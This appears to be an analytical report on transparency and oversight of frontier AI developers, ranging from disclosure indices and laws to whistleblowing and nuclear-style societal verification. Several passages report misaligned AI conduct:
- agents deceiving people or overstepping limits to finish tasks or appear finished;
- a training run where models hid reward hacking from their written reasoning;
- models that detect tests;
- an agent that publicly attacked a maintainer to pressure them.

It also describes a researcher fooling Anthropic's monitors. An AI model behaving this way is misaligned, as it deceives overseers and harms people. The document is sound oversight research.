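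The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The Index's researchers suspect that these five companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a high one.

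Changes in method explain part of the rise and fall in scores. In 2024 the researchers began to accept reports in which companies made new information public, which produced much of the improvement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. Mistral lost 37 points in a year, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The new indicators can't account for all of the fall, because a few companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the compute, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but left them out in 2025.

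AI companies are most secretive about training data, compute and how people use their products. They publish many test results but rarely give enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score came from memorized answers.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping their own promises too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept commitments they made in 2023. On average, the companies earned little more than half of the available marks. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, although a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how.

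The information a company publishes at release can also go out of date. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on whether they disclose changes to models already in use. The average score was 44% of the available points, with OpenAI highest at 62% and Meta lowest at 22%. Firms that run other companies' models for customers did better on a separate, shorter test, but most did not fully disclose whether they had compressed a model to make it cheaper to run. A customer may therefore be using something different from the model evaluators tested.

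Some disclosures have improved. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI's release documents for GPT-5.4 Thinking contained the first routine report on how much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning. OpenAI later disclosed an unfavourable result, that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was notably harder to monitor. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish such results, but Anthropic defines the terms differently, which makes it hard to compare models across companies.

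### METR's inspection

METR's Frontier Risk Report, a voluntary pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has given outsiders their deepest look into these companies. It examined whether AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. That depended on what the agents could do, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

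METR outlined its argument about the risk, then wrote a questionnaire to fill in the missing facts. One question was whether any model could think in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read, instead of ordinary language. All four companies said they did not use such designs. Cotra recalled on Planned Obsolescence that METR received "a Very Official Response" after its contacts had passed their answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff had reviewed them.

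METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew on more than the answers. It lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were markedly worse at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The companies had privately reported some of the incidents METR considered, so no outsider could have compiled the same list.

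In the most unusual part of the work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the software that monitors for one. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that they would have caught him almost at once if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. Since current models have to do their hard thinking in writing, METR concluded that it would be very difficult for them to do what he did. A test by one researcher at one company is weak evidence about the other three companies, and METR's conclusion about current models depends on their written reasoning staying readable. OpenAI's later disclosure about GPT-6 Astra is a reason to repeat the test.

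METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In its progress report to supporters, METR calls this work the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. It goes deeper than anything else described here, but it covers one month in early 2026, and the companies have since built newer models.

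Secrecy affected the quality of the work as well as what the public could read. Because the companies could redact anything they had shared, for some months only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. For the test at Anthropic, the group was a single person, who hid how it was going from his own manager in meetings. Once the redactions were settled and METR could talk to a wider circle, Cotra writes, "a whole host of new considerations and framings naturally cropped up". METR had also needed to tie every question to misalignment, which left it little room to find risks it had not already thought of.

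Developers sometimes open a smaller part of their work in the same way. In May 2026, METR published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report in which the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR 2026). Anthropic supplied non-public material for the review, though no law required it to. Developers also have no legal obligation to repeat either exercise.

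### The models nobody outside has heard of

METR's pilot matters because the disclosure laws are weakest on the internal use of unreleased models. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a commercial reason to expect more such use. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that automates their work can build better models faster and use those models to pull further ahead, so it may eventually prefer to keep its best model for itself rather than sell it.

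The primer focuses on two dangers. The first is that a model covertly pursuing its own goals could gain resources and influence while helping to build its successors. The second is that a company could gain enough power through rapid internal progress to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. Both are forecasts. The primer concedes that no public evidence shows whether companies apply lighter scrutiny to the models they use internally, and this lack of evidence is a large part of the problem.

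Apollo's researchers examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts from America and Europe and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover a company's use of its own model. California's SB 53 has since ruled out that reading in the state by defining deployment as only making a model available to somebody else, so the duty to publish a risk summary begins at release. New York and Illinois copied the definition.

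All three laws deal with internal use separately, through confidential reports. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, the regulator must agree to the schedule. Under a quarterly schedule, the 42 days between Mythos's internal release and its system card could fall between two summaries. The California office would also see only the summary, and a company that had made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. However, the company's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, so a company that skipped a promised assessment would be breaking the law.

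The other rules do little to close the gap. A recital in the EU's AI Act indicates that its duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the developer plans to sell the model in Europe, the requirement to report large training runs may still alert the Commission to it early. China's 2023 measures exempt models that companies do not offer to the Chinese public. The Transparency Index scores each company's flagship model, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing a stronger model it has not released.

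Apollo proposes that AI companies write a system card before internal use begins and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Under this proposal, officials would have received a system card for Mythos six weeks before the public one appeared.

### The reasons for withholding

SB 53 allows a company to redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Companies also have reason to withhold information because disclosures can be used against them in court, but the law does not list this as a ground for redaction.

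Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold training methods, since a rival could copy a cheaper method within weeks of reading about it. It is a weaker reason to withhold much of what the Transparency Index covers. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly all of it and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and is not competing to build the most capable model. Trade secrecy also doesn't usually justify withholding a fact from a regulator who is bound to confidentiality. The hardest case is the existence of a new internal model, because disclosing that alone might lead competitors to speed up. Delaying publication briefly would address some of that concern, and developers could still tell officials at once.

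Security justifies withholding details that would help an attacker, such as the layout of a company's defences or the exact steps by which a model produced something dangerous, but it seldom justifies withholding the overall finding. METR, for example, publicly reported that a researcher had defeated Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but it did not publish instructions for doing so. Each additional confidential report to a regulator also carries some risk, because the regulator's files can leak or be stolen. SB 53 therefore restricts internal-use reports to officials with a specific need to know, which also means fewer people can spot a problem in them.

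Legal risk is probably one reason developers disclose so little about their training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case over its data for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists its sources may be giving evidence to the next claimant. From the public's point of view, this is the weakest reason for withholding the information, because the people with a claim are among those who most need it. Legal risk also has a serious consequence for safety, because lawyers may advise a company to write fewer risk assessments if these could later serve as evidence that it knew of a danger. SB 53 offers limited protection by excusing false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

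The table sets out who can see what in December 2026, with later duties marked.

| Subject | Public | Regulators | Only the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of released models | Summaries of risk tests and their results | Fuller reports in the EU; security assessments in China | Complete test records and results it chose not to report |
| Changes to released models | Uneven notices | Updates on substantial changes | Many smaller adjustments |
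| Training data and compute | A summary of training content under EU law; usually little about compute | Technical documents, if the EU's AI Office demands them | Full datasets, failed experiments and the division of compute between teams |
| Training methods | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Outlines in EU documentation; explanations to Chinese inspectors on request | Algorithmic secrets |
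| Safety incidents | Voluntary accounts; anonymous annual summaries from California starting in 2027 | Incidents that meet the legal definitions | Near misses and anything below the thresholds |
| Internal use of unreleased models | General policies, METR's findings and occasional leaks | Periodic summaries of risk assessments in California, and in New York from 2027 | Which models it is using, for what work and with what permissions |
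| Compliance with its own framework | The company's word; redacted audit reports from Illinois after audits begin in 2028 | Whatever an investigation turns up | Day-to-day decisions and the arguments behind them |

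## Whether outsiders can understand and act on what they are shown

Even if a new law forced AI companies to publish everything they now keep to themselves, outsiders would have no more control over AI unless somebody read the material, understood it, had the power to act on it, and did so. Heald's definition of effective transparency, which requires an audience able to use the information, already implies most of these conditions.

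If each of the five links in such a chain holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. Making release certain would raise that only to 41%. In the earlier deterrence model, 33% is enough to deter a company that stands to gain 10 and lose 40, because the threshold there is 20%. For a company that stands to gain 1,000 and lose the same 40, the threshold is 96%, so every link would have to hold more than 99% of the time. In practice, links tend to hold or fail together, since a regulator with no power has little reason to read what is released, so some chains will hold almost always and others almost never.

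### How each link fails

Disclosure fails when a company publishes late or publishes something false. Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. In the meantime, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release, but did not say what the tests had found. False disclosure is worse, because readers act on it. Enron, an American energy trader, collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge losses from investors. Fung, Graham and Weil point out in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that this happened under the federal rules on company accounts, the oldest and most trusted disclosure system in the United States.

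Outsiders cannot properly review what they are shown when there is too much of it. By early 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, FDA staff can assess any one of these devices, but the total number strains an agency that has lost about 15% of its workforce.

People can also read a disclosure without knowing how to act on it. In 2002 the Bush administration introduced colour-coded terrorism alerts, and Fung and colleagues report that each rise in the threat level left millions of Americans unsure how to protect themselves. Many eventually ignored the alerts. AI developers face a version of this problem because their readers need different things. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company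 who build systems in which several AI agents work together. One interviewee wanted users to know what a tool could not do. Another thought that developers needed detailed records to find bugs, while a summary was better for ordinary users. A single document would probably not serve both developers and ordinary users well.

Outsiders often lack the power to act even when they have good information. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina already has binding rules that make its government's AI systems visible to the state itself. Its rules also direct agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but state that this creates no enforceable right, so someone who never receives a notice can't demand one. The state's AI-specific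 procedures for challenging and correcting decisions are still only advisory. The researchers worry that inventories and published plans will win public trust before any protection exists. Their study covers governments' own use of AI, but frontier models raise the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has no authority to stop a model's release if the institute's tests produce alarming results.

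People with both knowledge and power may fail to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor civilian nuclear programmes, has strong methods for detecting violations, but its board did not find Iran in breach until June 2025, years after the violations.

### What older disclosure laws achieved

Fung, Graham and Weil compared fifteen American disclosure policies and three international ones, and found that some were costly failures while others clearly worked. The successful policies gave people facts they wanted when and where they were already making a decision. They also found that disclosure systems are more likely to decay than to improve. The systems that improved had strong groups representing their readers, content those readers could understand, and benefits for at least some of the organisations that had to disclose.

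In an earlier article, *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (2006), Weil, Fung and colleagues tested the main idea on eight policies. They judged how far each policy's information had become part of the daily routines of both its readers and the organisations it covered, then compared these judgements with existing research on whether the policy worked. Both sides matter. For a nutrition label to work, shoppers have to use it, and the manufacturer has to notice and change the recipe.

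Eight policies is a small sample, and researchers who already know which ones succeeded may be generous in judging how well those policies fitted people's routines. *Finding a Better Disinfectant* (Plume, 2021) is much more pessimistic, arguing that compulsory disclosure often fails and sometimes causes the conduct it was supposed to prevent. Still, the idea of routines helps predict where disclosure about AI will have an effect. A hospital choosing between two AI products might well compare their safety reports. But nobody outside a laboratory makes routine decisions about a model that the laboratory uses only internally, so a published report on that model would have an effect only if a regulator, or somebody else with a reason to act, were ready to use it.

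Restaurant hygiene grades were long the favourite example of a disclosure law that worked. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade from their health inspections in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. The result was easy to believe because a diner sees the grade at the door, knows what a C means and can eat somewhere else.

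In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that the result did not hold with better data. Their article, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, points out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades appeared, so admissions there were likely to fall anyway. Other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, showed the same apparent improvement.

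This should make anyone cautious about promising that a disclosure law will make AI safer, though it doesn't prove that the restaurant grades were useless. Los Angeles had thousands of restaurants, a common illness to count and neighbouring counties for comparison, and researchers still took sixteen years to correct the mistake. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the catastrophes that most worry their critics are too rare to count. The public also can't avoid a company's internal model the way diners can avoid a restaurant with a dirty kitchen.

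### What people do when someone is watching

Disclosure can also change the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied this at a factory in southern China that had 14,000 workers and was then the second largest mobile phone factory in the world. Managers could see across floors as long as several football fields, and the colour of each worker's hat showed their role. Bernstein had three students, all born and raised in China, take jobs on the production lines. Only three senior managers knew who they were.

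Workers had invented quicker ways to do their jobs, but they followed the official procedure whenever a manager was looking. Hiding these methods took effort and kept good ideas from spreading. Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment. A curtain between the workers and their managers raised productivity by 10 to 15%, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet.

The curtain hid how people worked, but managers could still count the phones they made, so the experiment supports Heald's view that outsiders should see results and be careful about watching operations. An AI researcher who expects every message to become public may stop writing down doubts, or engage in the "safety theater" that some people fear full publication would encourage.

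Bernstein's findings from a phone factory apply only partly to AI regulation, however. He measured output, and a regulator isn't trying to help a laboratory produce dangerous models faster. The privacy that lets honest workers experiment also lets careless ones cut corners, and in an AI company preventing that may matter more than raising output. The factory workers were also hiding from bosses who could punish them, whereas an outside inspector usually has no say over employees' pay. The experiment is a good argument against filming every researcher at work, but it gives little reason to exclude outside inspectors.

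### Overseers who cannot evaluate the system

A competent person could have understood everything disclosed under these older laws, but that may stop being true with advanced AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper by Tony Rost, argues that oversight depends on an overseer who can evaluate the system independently, and that the overseer becomes less able to do so as the system's abilities outgrow their own.

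The least capable system in the six arrangements Rost compares is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts little better than untrained volunteers do. Its workings are a trade secret, but any competent statistician could assess it if a court forced the company to disclose them. The most capable systems are frontier models. Rost cites evidence that they can detect when they are being tested, with an accuracy approaching 80%, and adjust their answers. An inspector with the weights and all the training logs might therefore still not know how a model would behave in ordinary use. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but AI evaluators, who can show that a model has an ability, have no comparable way to show that it lacks one.

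The paper distinguishes six sources of opacity. Disclosure removes the opacity caused by trade secrecy, and it helps somewhat when there is too much to review or when technical committees decide what a law's vague words mean. According to Rost, it does not help when there is nothing physical to measure, when the model games the test, or when a company designs, runs and grades its own test.

The point about gaming seems right to me in substance, and it is the hardest for advocates of transparency to answer.

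The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that disclosure fails because AI systems become more capable. Rost rated each arrangement on six criteria, such as accountability and the power to correct mistakes, and counted those on which it was strained or failing. The count was three for the COMPAS sentencing software, one for the FDA, three for the EU's AI Act, four for Britain's AI Security Institute and all six for AI companies' voluntary commitments. The remaining case, nuclear inspection, served only as an analogy. The FDA did best, largely because it has legal powers such as recalls, even though the devices it regulates are more sophisticated than COMPAS. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts hardly rise with capability. Rost acknowledges this and offers the findings as hypotheses for other raters to test.

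A company that marks its own test also lacks an outside examiner, a problem that has little to do with how capable its model is. A legislature can supply an examiner, as Illinois will when its audits begin. Rost writes that a highly capable system hidden by ordinary secrecy would count against the scheme. Mythos came close to being such a case in March 2026, when the public did not know it existed and a single announcement would have changed that. The scheme can accommodate this case because it allows several kinds of opacity to occur together, but disclosure can plainly still help at the frontier.

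Some kinds of control don't require understanding the system. Rost notes that a regulator can order a system shut down without knowing how it works. The difficulty is knowing when to give the order, because someone has to notice the signs of danger first.

### When pressure makes the record less truthful

The written reasoning of AI models is one place to look for warning signs. In METR's test at Anthropic, the researcher's notes would have exposed him. But a model's written reasoning may leave things out. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

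Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for "reward hacking" was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

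In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run.

If the model had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts had then risen by 26%, as the signs of them did, the number it did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. An inspector who counted only suspicious words would still have reported a 61% improvement.

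This was one small run that relied on indirect signs of hacking. Google could still find the silent shortcuts by examining the solutions, which is somewhat reassuring. Inspectors should therefore compare a model's account of its work with the work itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

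Publishing a company's logs could bring back the same pressure. If newspapers quoted the most alarming passages, the company would have a commercial reason to train its models to write blander logs. A rule requiring companies to hand over logs would need a second rule against making them blander first.

### AI that reads the records

Overseers could use AI to address many of these difficulties. A regulator with twenty staff can't read millions of logs, but its models could. Researchers already work this way on a small scale. Gaikwad and colleagues, for example, used a model to help classify the provisions in their 49 documents, and people reviewed the results. Naik and colleagues note that errors pass from one agent to another and become harder to trace, so automated reading may become unavoidable as companies use more agents.

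Even with such tools, people would have many records to check. Suppose a regulator has a million records, 100 of which describe a real violation, and its tool catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other records. The tool will find 90 violations, miss ten, and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be genuine. Somebody would have to check all the flagged records, though that is far easier than checking a million.

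The more serious objection is that overseers would have to trust the tools, which have some of the same faults as the systems they are reading about. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but that does not rule out cheating. A model that cheats on its own task might also report that it has read a log when it hasn't.

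A model that reads disclosures for a regulator could also be in a position to protect other models, or itself. Anthropic (2026) has searched for misaligned behaviour in simulations with models from six developers. It also describes a real case in which a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force them to reconsider. The agent's target was a human reviewer, though the agent was not itself employed to inspect anyone.

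Overseers who use an AI model to read records can test it by planting known violations and counting how many it reports. This is a better test than having a second model check the first, because the second would need checking too. Overseers can also use models from competing developers, and have people reread a random sample of the records that the model passed as harmless. With these precautions, an AI reader could be useful well before anyone fully trusts it. The precautions work best against ordinary error. A model that can recognise a safety test might also recognise planted violations, and report them while ignoring the real ones.

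### Evidence that officials explain away

Even a perfect reader would have to report its findings to a person, who may not want to believe them. The AI Futures Project considers this danger in its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. In some of the failures it imagines, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or leaders who want their own projects to succeed underestimate the risks.

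Penalties do little to prevent self-deception, because they work by deterring people who know they are cheating. An official who sees a gap in the chip records and sincerely decides it is an accounting error isn't weighing the odds of getting caught. More transparency may not help either, since a longer record offers more material for an innocent explanation. The danger is greatest where evidence needs interpretation, as with a company's argument that its model is safe, and smaller where inspectors can simply count items such as chips.

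One remedy is to agree on what the evidence will mean before it arrives. The FDA lets the maker of an AI device agree in advance on the changes it may make after approval, and any other change requires a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* suggests treating frontier models the same way, with thresholds that automatically trigger an outside examination. An official could then ignore a warning only by openly breaking a rule. But somebody has to prevent changes to the thresholds. When Anthropic revised its own safety policy in May 2025, outside observers thought it had weakened several commitments, and no external body had the power to object.

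Another suggestion is a code of conduct under which officials promise to report embarrassing findings and admit their mistakes. This might help honest officials do so, but it relies on the people whose judgement is in doubt. Having someone with nothing to lose also read the evidence is probably a better safeguard, because officials find it easiest to explain away a warning when nobody else has seen the evidence behind it. Usually somebody else has seen it, starting with the engineers who produced it.

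## Reporting by insiders and citizens

The people who work on a secret project know about it before any inspector does. In his 1946 essay *Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?*, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested using that knowledge, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University. The idea is now called societal verification, in which citizens and insiders, instead of specialist inspectors and instruments, detect violations of a treaty or rule.

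Two Americans independently developed this method in the 1950s. Lewis Bohn wrote a memorandum on it for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 1956. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, called his version "inspection by the people". A later RAND paper, *Psychological inspection* (1960), describes the method as looking for violations in people rather than in places.

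Melman (1958) estimated in *Inspection for Disarmament* that a country cheating on a disarmament agreement would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the world's larger land areas. Building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work, and each missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts. A government might hide the factories, but it would also need thousands of people to keep quiet, and a single defector could expose the project. Melman mentions one group that made arms inside a leather tannery. The stench kept inspecting officers out, but it would not have hidden the arms from the people who worked there.

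Small projects are harder to catch this way. Melman asked three teams to plan how to evade an inspection system, and he agreed with one of them that it was best to hide weapons before the inspections began. Portnoy (1971) argues in *Arms Control Procedure* that neither superpower could build enough missiles to upset a balance of more than a thousand on each side without many thousands of its citizens knowing. But a few scientists and politicians, Portnoy adds, might break a total ban by assembling three or four warheads that fitted into suitcases.

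Informants would also need a safe way to contact inspectors. Melman proposed the ordinary post because inspectors could test it by constantly mailing themselves letters from all over the country. If any letters went missing or showed signs of tampering, inspectors would know that somebody was interfering.

### Rotblat's scheme

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists, revived the idea after the Cold War and gave it its present name. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, argued that inspectors who detect 90 to 95% of violations are good enough for most weapons but not for a treaty that abolishes nuclear ones, because a state that kept even a few warheads could blackmail a disarmed world. He wanted citizens to help close the gap. His scheme works as follows:

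1. The treaty gives every citizen the right and the duty to report attempted violations in their own country.
2. Each member state puts the same right and duty into its domestic law, so that telling outsiders about a secret weapons programme is no longer treason. Bohn had also wanted to make it a crime to conceal a violation.
3. Governments may not penalise anyone who reports, and informants and their families can get asylum. Rotblat quotes these terms from a plan by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn for revising the United Nations Charter.
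4. Reports go to an international authority under the United Nations, which has offices in the member countries and advertises how to reach them.
5. The authority screens the reports. It disregards anonymous ones and looks into the informant's good faith before it acts, and it may penalise people who lie deliberately. A few genuine reports are enough to start an investigation.

Rotblat left some of the hardest details for further study, including when to confront a government with the evidence and what sanctions to apply. He also had doubts about paying informants, since money might encourage false reports. Szilard had suggested a tax-free award of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and would get back if the information proved wrong.

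Rotblat expected most from scientists and engineers. He wanted their professional organisations to keep a register of experts and notice when somebody changed jobs or stopped publishing. He thought they could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues, though people who had changed jobs for private reasons might still feel spied on.

### Hoaxes, closed societies and disloyalty

False reports could overwhelm the authority or set off an international crisis, and a government planning to cheat might send them itself to discredit the system. Portnoy looked for reassurance in the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications between 1953 and 1970. It rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government to comment, and only about 18 cases went on to a higher body. An institution can therefore sift through a large number of complaints,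 even if it rejects most of them.

False reports are harder to sift out when informants are afraid. Rotblat's rule against anonymous reports would stop many hoaxes, but it would also shut out people with good reason to hide their names. Bohn wanted telephone offices that could take anonymous calls. The authority could perhaps satisfy both men by learning an informant's name and keeping it from the government. Portnoy suggested passing reports to a rival power, which could compare them with its satellite pictures and other intelligence. He recognised that this might expose legitimate military secrets and cause endless quarrels.

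Dictatorships present a more serious difficulty. Melman conceded that inspectors in the Soviet Union would have to do almost all the work themselves, because citizens could not criticise the government without fear of reprisal. Rotblat argued that if Saddam Hussein's Iraq refused to sign the treaty, other states would assume that it wanted nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions. If it signed, it would have to admit the authority's offices, which would make it easier for Iraqis to report. The offices might help, but a government can let one open and still frighten people away from it, so its willingness to sign is weak evidence that citizens will be free to report. When a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1960 whether he would accept such a system, he offered to sign it "at any time".

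The scheme would therefore expose cheating in open countries more often than in closed ones, which gives open countries a reason to reject any treaty that depends heavily on it. Portnoy's answer was to use citizens' reports at first to supplement other checks, and to rely on them more as confidence grew.

Many people would also feel that reporting on their own country was a betrayal. Rotblat acknowledged this and compared it to schoolchildren's contempt for telling tales. He hoped that a legal duty would remove the stigma and that people would become loyal to mankind as well as to their nation. Portnoy doubted that a legal duty would be enough. He expected people who faced contradictory demands from their government to do nothing, especially if new circumstances seemed to justify breaking the treaty. He thought they would be more likely to report if they believed the treaty served their country's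 interests.

### The 1958 poll

William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, tried to find out how many people would report. In March 1958 polling organisations put three questions to 3,629 people in six countries, and Melman's book includes Evan's analysis of the answers. The first question asked whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would use regular inspections to make sure no nation made nuclear weapons or missiles. The second asked whether they favoured making it each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them. The third asked whether they would report to the organisation if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly attempting to make forbidden weapons.

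| Country | People polled | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal. It fell in most countries but rose in the United States. Some Americans opposed inspection because they thought the Russians could not be trusted, while others said they would report because citizens should obey the law. Evan also asked 76 New York members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation, and 59% said they would report. In all six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report.

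Scientists and engineers, who would be most likely to recognise a violation, were more willing than others to report one. Of the 51 in the poll, 84% said they would, compared with 69% of the other 3,578 people. Rotblat concluded that they were the key group for societal verification. The difference between the two percentages is probably too large to be chance, but a sample of 51 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and Evan reached 51 only by combining all six countries.

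The answers are weak evidence of what people would do. Evan pointed out that the idea was new and hypothetical, so people's opinions about it were probably not strong. Nobody risked a job or a prison sentence by answering yes. Portnoy noted that many people may have taken "someone" in the question to mean a criminal or a foreign agent and never considered their own government. The pollsters also had no access to the Soviet Union or its allies, and 43% of the Japanese sample were college graduates.

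Evan was more hopeful about the period after a treaty came into force, because public opinion tends to shift in favour of a law once it passes. Melman replied to doubts about the poll that even half the stated number of informants would be a massive source of support. Even if only one in eighty of the willing scientists kept their word, each scientist would have about a 1% chance of reporting, which might be enough in a large project.

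### From informants to satellite pictures

The idea lost support later in the 1960s. Bansak (2012), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributes this to the worsening Cold War and to the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which gave governments another way to check on each other. Portnoy tried to revive it in 1971 for missiles with several warheads, because satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. The superpowers did not adopt his plan.

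Private analysts took up part of the work instead. In the 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, began publishing detailed inventories of nuclear arsenals from open sources. Commercial satellite pictures became available in the 1990s, and independent researchers now use them to look for suspicious buildings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a working group's report, redefined societal verification around this kind of information. It describes a process in which governments and international organisations use what the public generates, including social media posts, and which expressly does not depend on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies".

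That definition leaves out insiders, the source Melman and Rotblat valued most. An analyst can find a building in a photograph, but only somebody inside can explain what people are doing there. Most analysts also work in America or Western Europe, and they tend to study countries that the United States and its allies already distrust. The Princeton workshop report borrows the phrase "selective gaze" for this habit. When a government suspects a site, analysts buy pictures of it, the press reports what they find, and politicians call for an investigation, which raises new questions about the same country. A violation somewhere that nobody suspects may get no attention from analysts, but an insider could still report it.

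Rotblat's scheme has never been fully tried. The workshop report calls the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons the only nuclear disarmament treaty so far. During its negotiation, supporters proposed a "Rotblat clause" to establish societal verification and protect those who took part, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Whistleblower law is AI's nearest equivalent to Rotblat's scheme. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them too little protection, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the dangers that worried them were legal. OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate.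 Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee.

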